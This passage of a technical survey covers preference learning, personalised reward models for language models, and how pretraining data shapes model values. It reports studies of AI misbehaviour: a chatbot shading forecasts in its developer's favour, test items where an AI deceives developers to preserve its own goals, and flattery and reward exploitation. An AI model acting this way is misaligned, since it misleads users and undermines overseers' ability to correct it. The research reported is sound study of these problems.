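A script that knew the true reward made most of these choices, so the half-hour estimate is optimistic for real people. The method still beat the earlier ones when a fifth of the choices were reversed at random, though human mistakes may be less random. On three robot-hand and robot-arm datasets with human choices, it did better than the earlier methods on one, slightly worse on another and about the same on the third.

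Another way to save effort is to reuse people's choices from other tasks. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from human comparisons on several source tasks. It matches pairs of clips from a new task to similar pairs from the old ones, then copies the labels with a confidence weight. The researchers report that it performs as well as or better than methods trained on human choices for the new task. It still has to train a policy for that task through practice, so it isn't zero-shot in the sense used for task vectors.

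It also assumes that people want similar things across tasks, such as little wasted motion and a stable grip. This is a reasonable guess about the user if the source choices were their own. But if other people made those choices, the copied labels describe what those people liked, so a user who wants the robot to take its time gets one that moves as fast as the others preferred.

### Demonstrations and instructions

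A demonstration can be turned into a reward function that rewards each state in proportion to how much more common it is in the demonstration than in the data. For a forward-backward model, the average of B(s) × r(s) over the data then becomes the average of B over the demonstration, as the table lists. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues show in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* that such models can imitate from a few demonstrations almost instantly, with no further training, and match or beat leading methods that learn from fixed data.

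This takes little effort for people who can perform the task themselves. But averaging over the whole demonstration treats everything the person did as something they wanted. If they stopped in the corridor to tie a shoelace on the way to the post room, part of z encodes stopping there.

Language requires even less of the person, and Sikchi and colleagues list it, along with video, among the inputs that zero-shot methods accept. A sentence has no features, so something must translate it into a form the model can use. For example, a language model could write a reward function as code, or a video generator could produce a demonstration to be matched to recorded states. Either way, if the request is "bring the mail quietly", the translator must determine whether "quietly" means driving slowly or staying away from the nursery. It will choose whatever its training data make likely, so value leakage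 is possible even if the control model is neutral.

### Wishes that no reward on states can express

All of these methods produce a reward for individual states or actions, but some wishes can't be expressed that way. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of particular histories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that can't be captured by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. They also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

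Suppose a robot leaves each of two doors open or shut every evening, and its owner wants exactly one left open, for fresh air without a draught. At the second door, the robot's state doesn't include what it did at the first. Let a and b be the discounted rewards for leaving the first door open or shut, and c and d the same for the second. The owner's wish requires a + d and b + c to each be higher than both a + c and b + d. But each pair of sums adds up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of rewards can meet this requirement.

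One fix is to add the first door to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple construction of this kind can resolve one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. But the developer has to anticipate the need, as with the nursery flag for goal-conditioned policies. The owner could also ask for the first door open and the second shut, which an ordinary reward can express. This works unless the first door sticks, in which case the robot has no reason to open the second instead.

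Richer ways of stating objectives handle the doors directly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that three of them can express a ranking with the same structure. A reward machine adds a small memory that changes the reward as events occur. Another method applies a nonlinear function to the total reward, so each open door could earn one point and the function could favour a total of exactly 1. Temporal logic could express the goal as "exactly one door is open at the end". None of these is best for everything. For example, when the outcome of every action is certain, temporal logic can only separate policies that satisfy the formula from those that don't, so it can't rank three policies from best to worst.

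Soft forward-backward representations extend the shared model to general utilities. They add a bonus for randomness during training, so the agent is more likely to choose actions with higher values but doesn't always take the best one. A person can therefore ask for the garden 70% of the time and the workshop 30%. With a bonus of standard size, the right z makes the garden worth 0.85 more than the workshop, since exp(0.85) is about 7/3. Short z vectors make behaviour nearly random, and the longest make it nearly deterministic.

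*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* proves that if the factorisation is exact, then for every differentiable general utility, some vector z gives a policy arbitrarily close to optimal. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that z. In practice, the system tries many values of z, uses the model to predict each policy's visits, and keeps the policy with the highest predicted utility. This search needs no new training.

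This still leaves out some everyday wishes, because general utilities depend on visits averaged over possible runs. If someone wants the robot to divide its day equally between two offices, it might instead pick one at random each morning and stay there. The average time in each office would be equal, but every day one office would get no service. To rule this out, the state would have to record how much time the robot has already spent in each office.

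### What a person's behaviour can't reveal

A person's reward function might be impossible to infer from their behaviour, even if it could be fully expressed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, the process that turns wishes into actions. People plan imperfectly, so the planner is unknown too. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

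Suppose someone always takes the corridor to the post room instead of the shorter route through the nursery. They may plan well and dislike entering the nursery, they may have no preference and follow a habit, or they may love the nursery but plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want. All three explanations predict the same walk every day, so further observation can't separate them.

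The last explanation sounds absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations can't rule it out. A perfect planner with a reward for exactly what the person did is about as simple as any explanation can be. A planner that does as badly as possible on the opposite reward is about equally simple, because reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the description. The true account of a person's particular wishes and weaknesses is probably more complicated than either.

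They reply that someone has to add assumptions about how people err, because observation alone can't supply them. Every method in this section makes such assumptions. Least squares treats a person's scores as their true wishes plus random error. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people choose better clips more often. These assumptions exclude the perverse planner, and most people would accept them.

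People often err in a consistent direction, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct the error. If someone keeps choosing the clip in which the robot moves fast, 2,000 comparisons will record a taste for speed very precisely, even if that person would hate living with such a robot. Asking in a different form can expose the conflict. The same person might demonstrate the task slowly, or give the fast robot a low score after a week at home. The system then has two task vectors for one person, and the data can't determine which to follow. The most defensible choice is usually to show the person what each would do and let them pick, although this assumes that people judge better when they see the consequences.

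## Sharing reward features across users of a language model

Comparing two short texts takes less effort than comparing two recordings of a robot, and developers of language models already collect many text comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see a prompt and two responses and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write responses that score well. The usual reward model gives each response a single score for all users, but a personalised reward model can score each response on several shared features and let each user weight them differently.

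### What a single score loses

Reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, with responses in place of clips. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, a rater prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The formula has no place for the rater's identity, so when people disagree, the model learns an average.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback of ignoring individual preferences. It considers a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A system that always gives the more popular response disappoints 49% of users every time. One that picks at random in the same proportions disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that adapts its response to each user could satisfy them all.

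A single score also can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. The best fit to these choices puts the two responses' scores log(51/49) = 0.04 apart, and the gap would be the same if every rater had chosen almost at random.

### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto and colleagues replace the single score with

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

which has the same form as the rewards for successor features. Here φ lists d reward features of the response, and the user weights w_h say how much person h values each one.

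Suppose there are two features, brevity and humour, and people ask how to fix a dripping tap. One response scores (1, 0.2) and the other (0.2, 0.9).

| User weights (brevity, humour) | Reward for first response | Reward for second response | Chance of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.2 | 1.3 | 71% |
| (−1, 1) | −0.8 | 0.7 | 18% |

Barreto and colleagues learn the features from raters' choices instead of naming them. They take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with d outputs, and train it together with every rater's weights. The only extra information they need is an anonymous ID for the rater who made each choice. For a new user, they freeze φ and fit only w_h to that person's choices. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it doesn't require people to explain their own taste.

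### More raters or more answers from each

With m raters who each judge n pairs, how well does a model's error on the training data predict its error on the whole population? Barreto and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

(1/3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18gm × (V_within/n + V_between) ) ]

where g = log(2/δ) and the error runs from 0 to 1. V_within measures how much the error varies among one person's judgements, and V_between how much its average varies from person to person.

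Only V_within is divided by n. If V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.043 with 100 raters judging 100 pairs each. Collecting a hundred times as many judgements from each rater reduces it only to 0.042, because the model still has no data from anyone else. Collecting the original 10,000 judgements from 10,000 raters instead reduces it to 0.006.

The bound concerns how far developers can trust the training error, not how low the error is. A rater who judges a single pair reveals almost nothing about their weights, so a practical dataset needs several judgements from each rater. When people agree, a model with personal weights can do no better than a single shared score, and it may need more data to do as well.

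The raters must also differ in how they weigh the features against each other. If every rater values brevity and humour equally, their choices depend only on the sum of the two features, so the model cannot learn them separately, however many such raters the developer recruits. A new user who likes brevity and hates jokes would then get responses that suit them poorly.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this intuition into a necessary and sufficient condition for a fixed set of users. Together, the users' weights must cover every direction in the feature space that can change which response is best. The simplest way to meet the condition is for the weights to span the whole space, which requires at least as many users as features. If the condition holds, a system that always acts on its current best estimate loses a bounded total amount of reward, however long it runs.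 Otherwise, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

That growth is slow, since the logarithm only doubles between a thousand interactions and a million. The theorem also assumes that rewards are exactly linear in the features and that each person's favourite response has a higher reward than the second-best by a fixed margin. Kang tested it only in simulation, with ten users and ten hidden features, and the losses almost stopped after an early learning period.

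### Predicting simulated users

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 prompts with pairs of responses. They ignored its original labels and simulated users who each like or dislike 13 features, which allows 8,192 possible users. A program can compute each feature, such as the length of a response, its share of adverbs or its share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. The model had no access to these features and learned its own from the choices of 60 simulated raters. Barreto and colleagues then adapted it to 500 new users. The table shows how often a version with 32 learned features predicted the new users' choices.

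| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 90 | 79% |

A model with a single score for everyone reached 63%. Thirty comparisons therefore improve results substantially, but someone who answers only five questions would be better off with the shared model. A sensible system would start from the shared weights and move away from them as evidence accumulates.

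Recording who made each choice was essential. When the researchers instead fitted personal weights on the features inside the single-score model, accuracy stayed at 63%, apparently because features learned from averaged choices had lost the differences between people.

Barreto and colleagues also put ten of a user's past choices into the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o and asked the models to predict the next one. Neither did better than chance. This is weak evidence about what prompting can do now, because newer models have long since replaced these two and a taste for adverbs is an unusual preference to ask a language model to detect.

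To get closer to real preferences, the researchers used publicly available reward models in place of users. They trained on the preferences of all but one of these models, then adapted to the last with 50 comparisons. The personalised model matched or beat the single score in most cases. The reward models standing in for users had learned from human choices, but each represents an average over many people. The researchers also removed every example on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test contains much more disagreement than the original data.

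Such stand-ins are common in this field. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its method on three widely used benchmarks, all with constructed or simulated users.

### Predicting real people

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, independently proposed the same formula under the name PReF and tried it on volunteers. Like the office robot that asked about its first letter rather than its tenth coffee, their system asks about what it knows least. It looks for pairs of responses with a large value of

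√( Δφ · H⁻¹Δφ )

where Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features and H records which differences the person has already judged. In simulation, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

The researchers showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, with two responses per prompt. They used the first 15 choices to fit the weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was tailored to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the tailored response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

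This is encouraging, especially since the features came from simulated users. But the volunteers compared responses tailored to them only with the default, not with responses tailored to someone else. If most people like, say, more detail than GPT-4o gives by default, the fitted weights would produce more detailed responses for nearly everyone, and these would win most comparisons even if the weights didn't capture any differences between people.

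Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a method that separates these two explanations. They split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

w_h = w_shared + δ_h

The experiments use two large collections of real choices. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment has 15,000 from five. After training, every δ_h is set to zero to measure how much accuracy drops.

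On Community Alignment, adding personal deviations to the shared weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise. The shared weights alone predicted roughly 67% of choices correctly, about 3 points better than the pretrained reward model they started from, so the system learned something about people in general but nothing about individuals. Restricting the test to people who had made at least 200 choices didn't help. For newcomers, fitting a personal deviation from five comparisons reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, and the difference shrank towards zero with more comparisons. On both datasets, a direction fitted to another person chosen at random predicted someone's choices as well as their own did.

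The method can find individual differences when they are strong. With simulated users who disagreed, a person's own direction outperformed another person's by 40 points. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They note that the data could still contain weaker preferences, or ones encoded differently. They also used the frozen internal states of one reward model, which may have discarded individual taste much as the single-score model of Barreto and colleagues did.

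*LoRe* (2025), another method with shared features, reported better accuracy than earlier approaches for both familiar and new users. Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in its published code. The code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so a model could identify the rejected responses by their brackets and quotation marks. With the bug fixed, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the bug had affected their figures.

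LoRe also requires weights to be positive and add up to 1, so it can't represent a user who dislikes a feature unless it learns a second feature that is the opposite of the first. On simulated users with one shared feature, LoRe did no better than chance, at 51%, while a version that allowed negative weights reached 89%. With two features, LoRe also reached 89%.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that the problem is treating a few choices as if they determined a person's weights. Their method, VRF, represents each user as a bell curve over a space of tastes. Each comparison contributes a curve, and the system combines these curves, giving more influence to the more certain ones. It then sets each weight according to how close the user's curve is to one of several shared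 curves that represent typical tastes. A new user with little data therefore ends up near tastes common in the population.

The prediction also becomes more cautious when the features that matter to a user disagree about a pair. If μ is the weighted average of the feature differences and s² their weighted variance, VRF predicts a preference with probability

σ( μ / √(1 + πs²/8) )

With μ = 2 and no disagreement, this gives 88%. With s² = 4, it gives 78%.

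The table shows how often three methods predicted the choices of users who were not in the training data.

| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated users) | TL;DR (human judgements of summaries) | PRISM (real users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

VRF cuts the single score's errors by almost half on simulated users but gains two points or less on real people. Even that gain may not come from personal weights, because VRF differs from the single-score model in other ways and Lee and colleagues don't report its results with the personal part removed. PReF, which had done well in its own tests, reached only 81.1% on new PersonalLLM users, nine points below the single score.

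VRF's clearer benefit is that it estimates its own uncertainty better. On PRISM, its predicted probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.08 for the single score. A system could use these probabilities to decide when to ask another question instead of guessing.

Part of the difficulty is that even trained annotators agree only moderately about which personalised responses are good, according to *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026). Reward models trained on their ratings reached a rank correlation of about 0.3 with human judgement, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the stronger language-model judges did about the same. The judges' weak correlation casts doubt on any result that relies on a language model as the judge, including Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 80% of the time on PRISM prompts.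 *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a given person, and the best model scored below 76% in every domain.

The choices researchers have collected from real people support a better shared reward much more clearly than they support individual ones. People may still want different things, but a dataset of choices between two competent answers may contain few cases where those differences matter.

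### Whether people can read their own weights

Someone who wants to specify an objective, rather than have it inferred, needs to know what the weights refer to. Learned features make this hard, because multiplying φ by any invertible matrix and w by its inverse leaves every reward unchanged. The data therefore can't determine whether a feature stands for brevity, humour or a mixture.

Shenfeld and colleagues label the main directions afterwards by showing GPT-4 the responses that score highest and lowest on each. On simulated users, this recovered contrasts such as informal versus formal. But Eldagla and colleagues found that the results of a similar naming method depend on which language model writes the examples. For the concept of repetition, examples from two models produced partly opposite directions, so a user who turned down "repetition" could get more of it.

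*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) starts with named features instead. GPT-4o reads a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions with several possible answers each, and lists 20 features on which the answers differ, such as playfulness. A small language model scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature, and the system fits one weight per feature to the answers a user picked. Users could read and correct these weights. However, the features are limited to differences GPT-4o found in the questionnaire, and the test users were fantasy characters and style profiles whose answers GPT-4o chose.

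### From weights to responses

A reward model only scores text, so the system still needs a way to act on the scores. The simplest way is reranking, where the language model writes N responses and the user sees the one with the highest personal score. Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 responses per prompt from two Gemma 2 models. Their simulated users preferred the personalised pick more often than the single-score pick, and the advantage grew with N.

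Writing N candidates to rerank takes N times as much computation as writing one response, and *FleetPilot* (2026) points out that the selected response can't be better than the best candidate. If 2% of a model's responses would suit an unusual user, 10 candidates include a suitable one 18% of the time, and 40 candidates do so 55% of the time. The people whom the default serves worst therefore gain least from each extra candidate. Fitting the weights takes almost no time by comparison. Lee and colleagues measured about a tenth of a second per user for methods that solve for the weights and under a thousandth of a second for VRF.

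In guided decoding, a second model predicts how much reward a partial response will eventually receive, and the system makes next words with higher predictions more likely as the language model writes. Guided decoding produces only one response, but it has to evaluate many possible words and needs access to the language model's word probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues used guided decoding on PRISM prompts and reranking on their other dataset, so they don't compare the two methods directly.

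Developers can also do the work in advance. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), they fine-tune one copy of a language model for each reward and then average the copies' parameters in whatever proportions a user wants:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

where θ₁ is the full set of parameters of the copy trained on the first reward and λ₁ its share. Ten features require ten training runs, after which each new user costs one average. There is no general reason why averaging two networks should produce one that balances their goals. It often works in practice, but the paper offers a guarantee only for rewards with a simple quadratic shape. A mixture with non-negative shares also has the same weakness as LoRe's weights, since it can't express a dislike without a copy trained for the opposite.

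FaST fine-tunes a separate model for every user. It repeatedly samples responses, ranks them by that user's reward and trains on the ranking. The data can stay on the user's device, but users no longer share a language model. Barreto and colleagues suggest passing w_h to a method such as successor features instead, but they didn't test this on a language model.

### Limits that apply to everyone

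Few people would let each user decide how much weight an assistant gives to not helping with violence. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can easily add hand-made features for agreed criteria such as safety and factuality. But giving such a feature the same fixed weight for everyone doesn't guarantee that safe responses score highest. Suppose an unsafe response loses 5 points. If a user has a weight of 3 on another feature that runs from −1 to 1, that feature can favor the unsafe response by up to 6 points, so it may still score higher than a safe one.

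A filter avoids this because it removes unsafe responses before the personal scores count. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) proposes combining personal rewards with a shared safety model in this way. It also warns that a reward fitted to a few of someone's past choices can exaggerate their preferences, and that a language model can learn to exploit the reward's errors. A filter also has errors, and a system that searches many responses for an extreme score is more likely to find them.

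Reranking adds some protection. Barreto and colleagues argue that if every candidate is accurate and decent, personal weights mostly affect matters such as style. But choosing only among these candidates also makes reranking weak for unusual users, so a developer can't remove that weakness without losing some of the protection. Guided decoding and fine-tuning can move further from the original model, so they need a stronger filter.

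Someone also has to decide what the filter covers. Barreto and colleagues recommend data collection rules that separate genuine disagreement on subjective matters from denial of facts and departures from prevalent ethical norms. In practice the developer writes those rules, and also chooses the raters and the number of features. "Prevalent" is an awkward standard here, since personal weights are meant to stop the majority's taste from deciding everything. Barreto and colleagues leave the question of what to filter to a wider public discussion, which is reasonable for a technical paper but gives developers no guidance in the meantime.

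The main argument for giving users wide choice is that a minority's preferences count as noise under a single reward, and personal weights could let an assistant represent that minority's views properly. Fixed criteria also reflect somebody's preferences, so a long list of them would bring back the problem that personalisation was meant to solve.

However, an assistant that learns what each person likes to read may learn to agree with them. Barreto and colleagues mention flattery, polarisation and echo chambers as risks. Errors in the inferred weights are another risk. The simulated users in their paper did worse with weights inferred from five comparisons than with the average, and on real data the personal part has so far added little. A developer who lets inferred weights influence serious matters would therefore be taking a risk for a small measured benefit.

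These arguments conflict less if the system treats inferred wishes differently from stated ones. Fifteen choices between pairs of answers are reasonable evidence about the length or tone someone prefers, and mistakes there do little damage. They are poor evidence that someone wants to be misled, even if that person picked the flattering answer every time, because people can enjoy flattery without wanting to be told something false. Changes to what an assistant presents as fact, or to how it treats other people, could require an explicit request, which the fixed rules would then allow or refuse.

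## Values that language models carry over from pretraining

Personal weights and fixed rules both act on a language model that already makes some answers more likely than others. Developers build an assistant from a base model, a network pretrained to predict the next word in a large collection of human writing. People's values are part of what the base model learns to predict, so it is not the neutral world model that decoupling needs, even though pretraining uses no reward function.

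In a maze, a world model predicts where each action leads, and a separate component chooses the action. A language model uses the same probabilities for both prediction and choice, because an assistant answers by sampling from its own predictions. Suppose 90% of the people who write about a question give answer A. A perfect predictor gives A a probability of 90%, so an assistant that samples from it answers A nine times out of ten. More accurate prediction can't correct this, because the predictor is already perfect.

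Preferences can also distort a model's forecasts. Qureshi describes an example from the AI researcher Owain Evans's work on value leakage. When users asked the chatbot Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, its developer. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. The example doesn't show whether the bias came from pretraining on human writing or from Anthropic's later training. To separate the two, researchers have to change one stage of training and hold the others fixed.

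### How the base model's probabilities reach the user

Developers usually tune a language model to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from where it started. For a prompt x, the tuned policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) under π − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, KL measures how far the tuned probabilities differ from the base model's, and β sets how much the reward counts. Written out, this is

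Σ π(y|x) × [ r(x, y) − (1/β) log( π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ) ], summing over every answer y

To find the best π, define a candidate policy

π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solve this equation for r(x, y) and put the result into the sum. The base probabilities cancel, which leaves

(1/β) × log Z(x) − (1/β) × KL(π, π_r)

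The choice of π affects only the second term, a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore π_r, which is the base probability times exp(β × reward), normalised. BREEZE's rule for staying close to recorded behaviour has the same form, with the recordings in place of the base model.

Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, a user's reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and β = 1. Before normalising, A has a weight of 0.9 and B has a weight of 0.1 × e, or about 0.27. The user therefore gets B 0.27/1.17 of the time, or 23%. If the base model's probabilities were reversed, the same reward would produce B 96% of the time. With the original probabilities, B becomes as likely as A only if its reward is higher by log 9, or about 2.2.

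Raising β helps, and at β = 3 the first base model gives B 69% of the time. But a higher β also multiplies any errors in the reward, and a developer can't remove the base probabilities entirely, because they keep the text fluent and on topic. Without them, an answer's probability would depend only on its reward. With β = 1, a good answer that scored 5 points more than a string of random letters would be about 148 times as likely as that string, but there are so many such strings that the system would almost always produce one. The base probability combines knowledge of language with a leaning towards A in a single number, much as a Q-function combines prediction with judgement.

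The formula describes the ideal result, which real training only approximates. Its "base" is the model that reward training starts from, usually one that has already learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Preferences from pretraining therefore enter the formula only if they survive that stage. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to find a solution close to the starting model even without the penalty.

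### Reward models built from the same base

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward is the user's own. In practice a reward model supplies it, and developers also build reward models from pretrained language models, which gives the base model a second way to influence the answer.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten of the leading open reward models on a public leaderboard, four built from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3 family. The researchers used 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each version, they recorded the reward that every model gave to hundreds of one-word answers.

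The words came from dictionaries in which psychologists sort words by the values they express. One dictionary separates agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), from communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. It would not have reversed if the models simply gave certain words high scores in both cases.

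The clearest contrast was between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When scoring answers to what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model rated variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model rated variants of "Freedom" highest. But the difference across all ten models was moderate. On average, the ten top-scoring answers of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Those of the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so communion words were still more common.

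Results from a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, were less consistent. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so some of the other differences may reflect a preference for particular words more than a value.

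To trace the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to the same words. The split between agency and communion was there, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the purely pretrained ones. They also turned the tuned-policy formula around. Given any two language models, someone can ask what reward would turn one into the other, and the answer is

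implied reward = (1/β) × log( π_Llama(y|x) / π_Gemma(y|x) ) + a constant

With scores weighted by how likely the models were to use each word, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The ten published reward models differed in more than their base model, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data left a smaller gap, but the models came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs.

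A reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama model at the largest amount of data. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers used a technique that preserves the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its preferences, so comparing them isn't a clean test of data quantity.

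Since only the starting model varied, the experiment shows that the choice of base causes the difference. It doesn't show that all of the difference comes from pretraining, because the researchers started from instruction-tuned versions, but the pretrained models show a matching pattern, so pretraining is the most likely source. The measurements cover only one-word answers to an odd question, and it is unclear how much a leaning towards "Freedom" changes a page of advice.

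The base model can influence the same answer both directly and through the reward model. In the example with answers A and B, suppose the reward model inherits a leaning towards A and records the user's preference for B as 0.5 instead of 1. B's share then falls from 23% to 15%. If the reward model wrongly favours A by 0.5, B's share is 6%, and raising β to 3 cuts it to 2%. Raising β therefore weakens the base model's direct influence but strengthens its influence through the reward.

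### Changing what the base model reads

Llama and Gemma differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which text produced which preference. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test with writing about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) each. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text from which a blocklist had removed about 9% of the documents, including most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added. These described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model, and behaving well in them for the other.

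Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to preserve the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is how often a model picked the misaligned one. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents to match about two-thirds of the questions and held back the rest.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions held back |
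|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents added about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Documents added about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text scored close to chance. The drop to 9% is more striking, and it also appeared on questions that no document had covered.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning, then training on preference pairs. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text scored 34% and the one trained with the documents about good behaviour scored 9%, so the gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra documents about AI behaving badly now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that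 post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model already has a clear representation of it.

This design can show that particular text causes a particular tendency, because almost nothing else varied. It provides weaker evidence about how persistent the tendency is, because the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests and did not target the behaviours in the test. Each model also came from a single training run.

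Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether it matters when during pretraining a model is taught values. They wrote a constitution, a statement of the values they wanted, and had a language model add short first-person comments based on it to a tenth of the pretraining documents. Some of their 3-billion-parameter models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining and others only near the end, and all then had the same post-training. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the models trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than those trained on them late. With smaller models and less text, the difference was only 4 points.

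In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution. The model whose pretraining data included comments on that article still cited it in conversation, at 21% of the usual rate on average, while a model trained without the comments never did. This is direct evidence that material from pretraining can carry over to the finished assistant without support from post-training, although citing a rule is closer to knowing it than to valuing it. The advantage on the dilemmas, however, appeared only when the post-training examples were written in a style that matched the comments.

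The two studies differ on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents in the last 1% of the base model's training, with a final score of 15%, compared with 13% when they added documents throughout. Their text and test were different from the other study's, so we can't yet conclude that values have to be introduced early.

### Whether later training erases the values

A person may hold values that post-training never mentions. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals, which ordinary post-training rarely covers. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion during midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and post-training. They then trained some copies on general helpful answers and others on programming, and used another language model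 to judge the copies' answers to 30 questions in English.

| Training after the compassion texts | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Imitating helpful answers | 35.7% |
| Imitating programming answers | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning for helpfulness | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning for programming | 30.3% |

The small rise after imitating programming answers could be chance, but the fall after imitating helpful answers is too large for that. The same gap appeared in other languages, even though all the later training was in English. So 5,000 examples unrelated to animals were enough to suppress much of the earlier value.

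Why they did so is less certain. Many answers in the helpful set are poorly written, and the model trained on that set also did worse on control questions, so it may have become worse at answering in general. The two reinforcement-learning runs also used different reward models. And Seawell and colleagues didn't apply the same training to a Llama model that hadn't been trained on the compassion texts, so the results don't show how much of the remaining compassion came from those texts.

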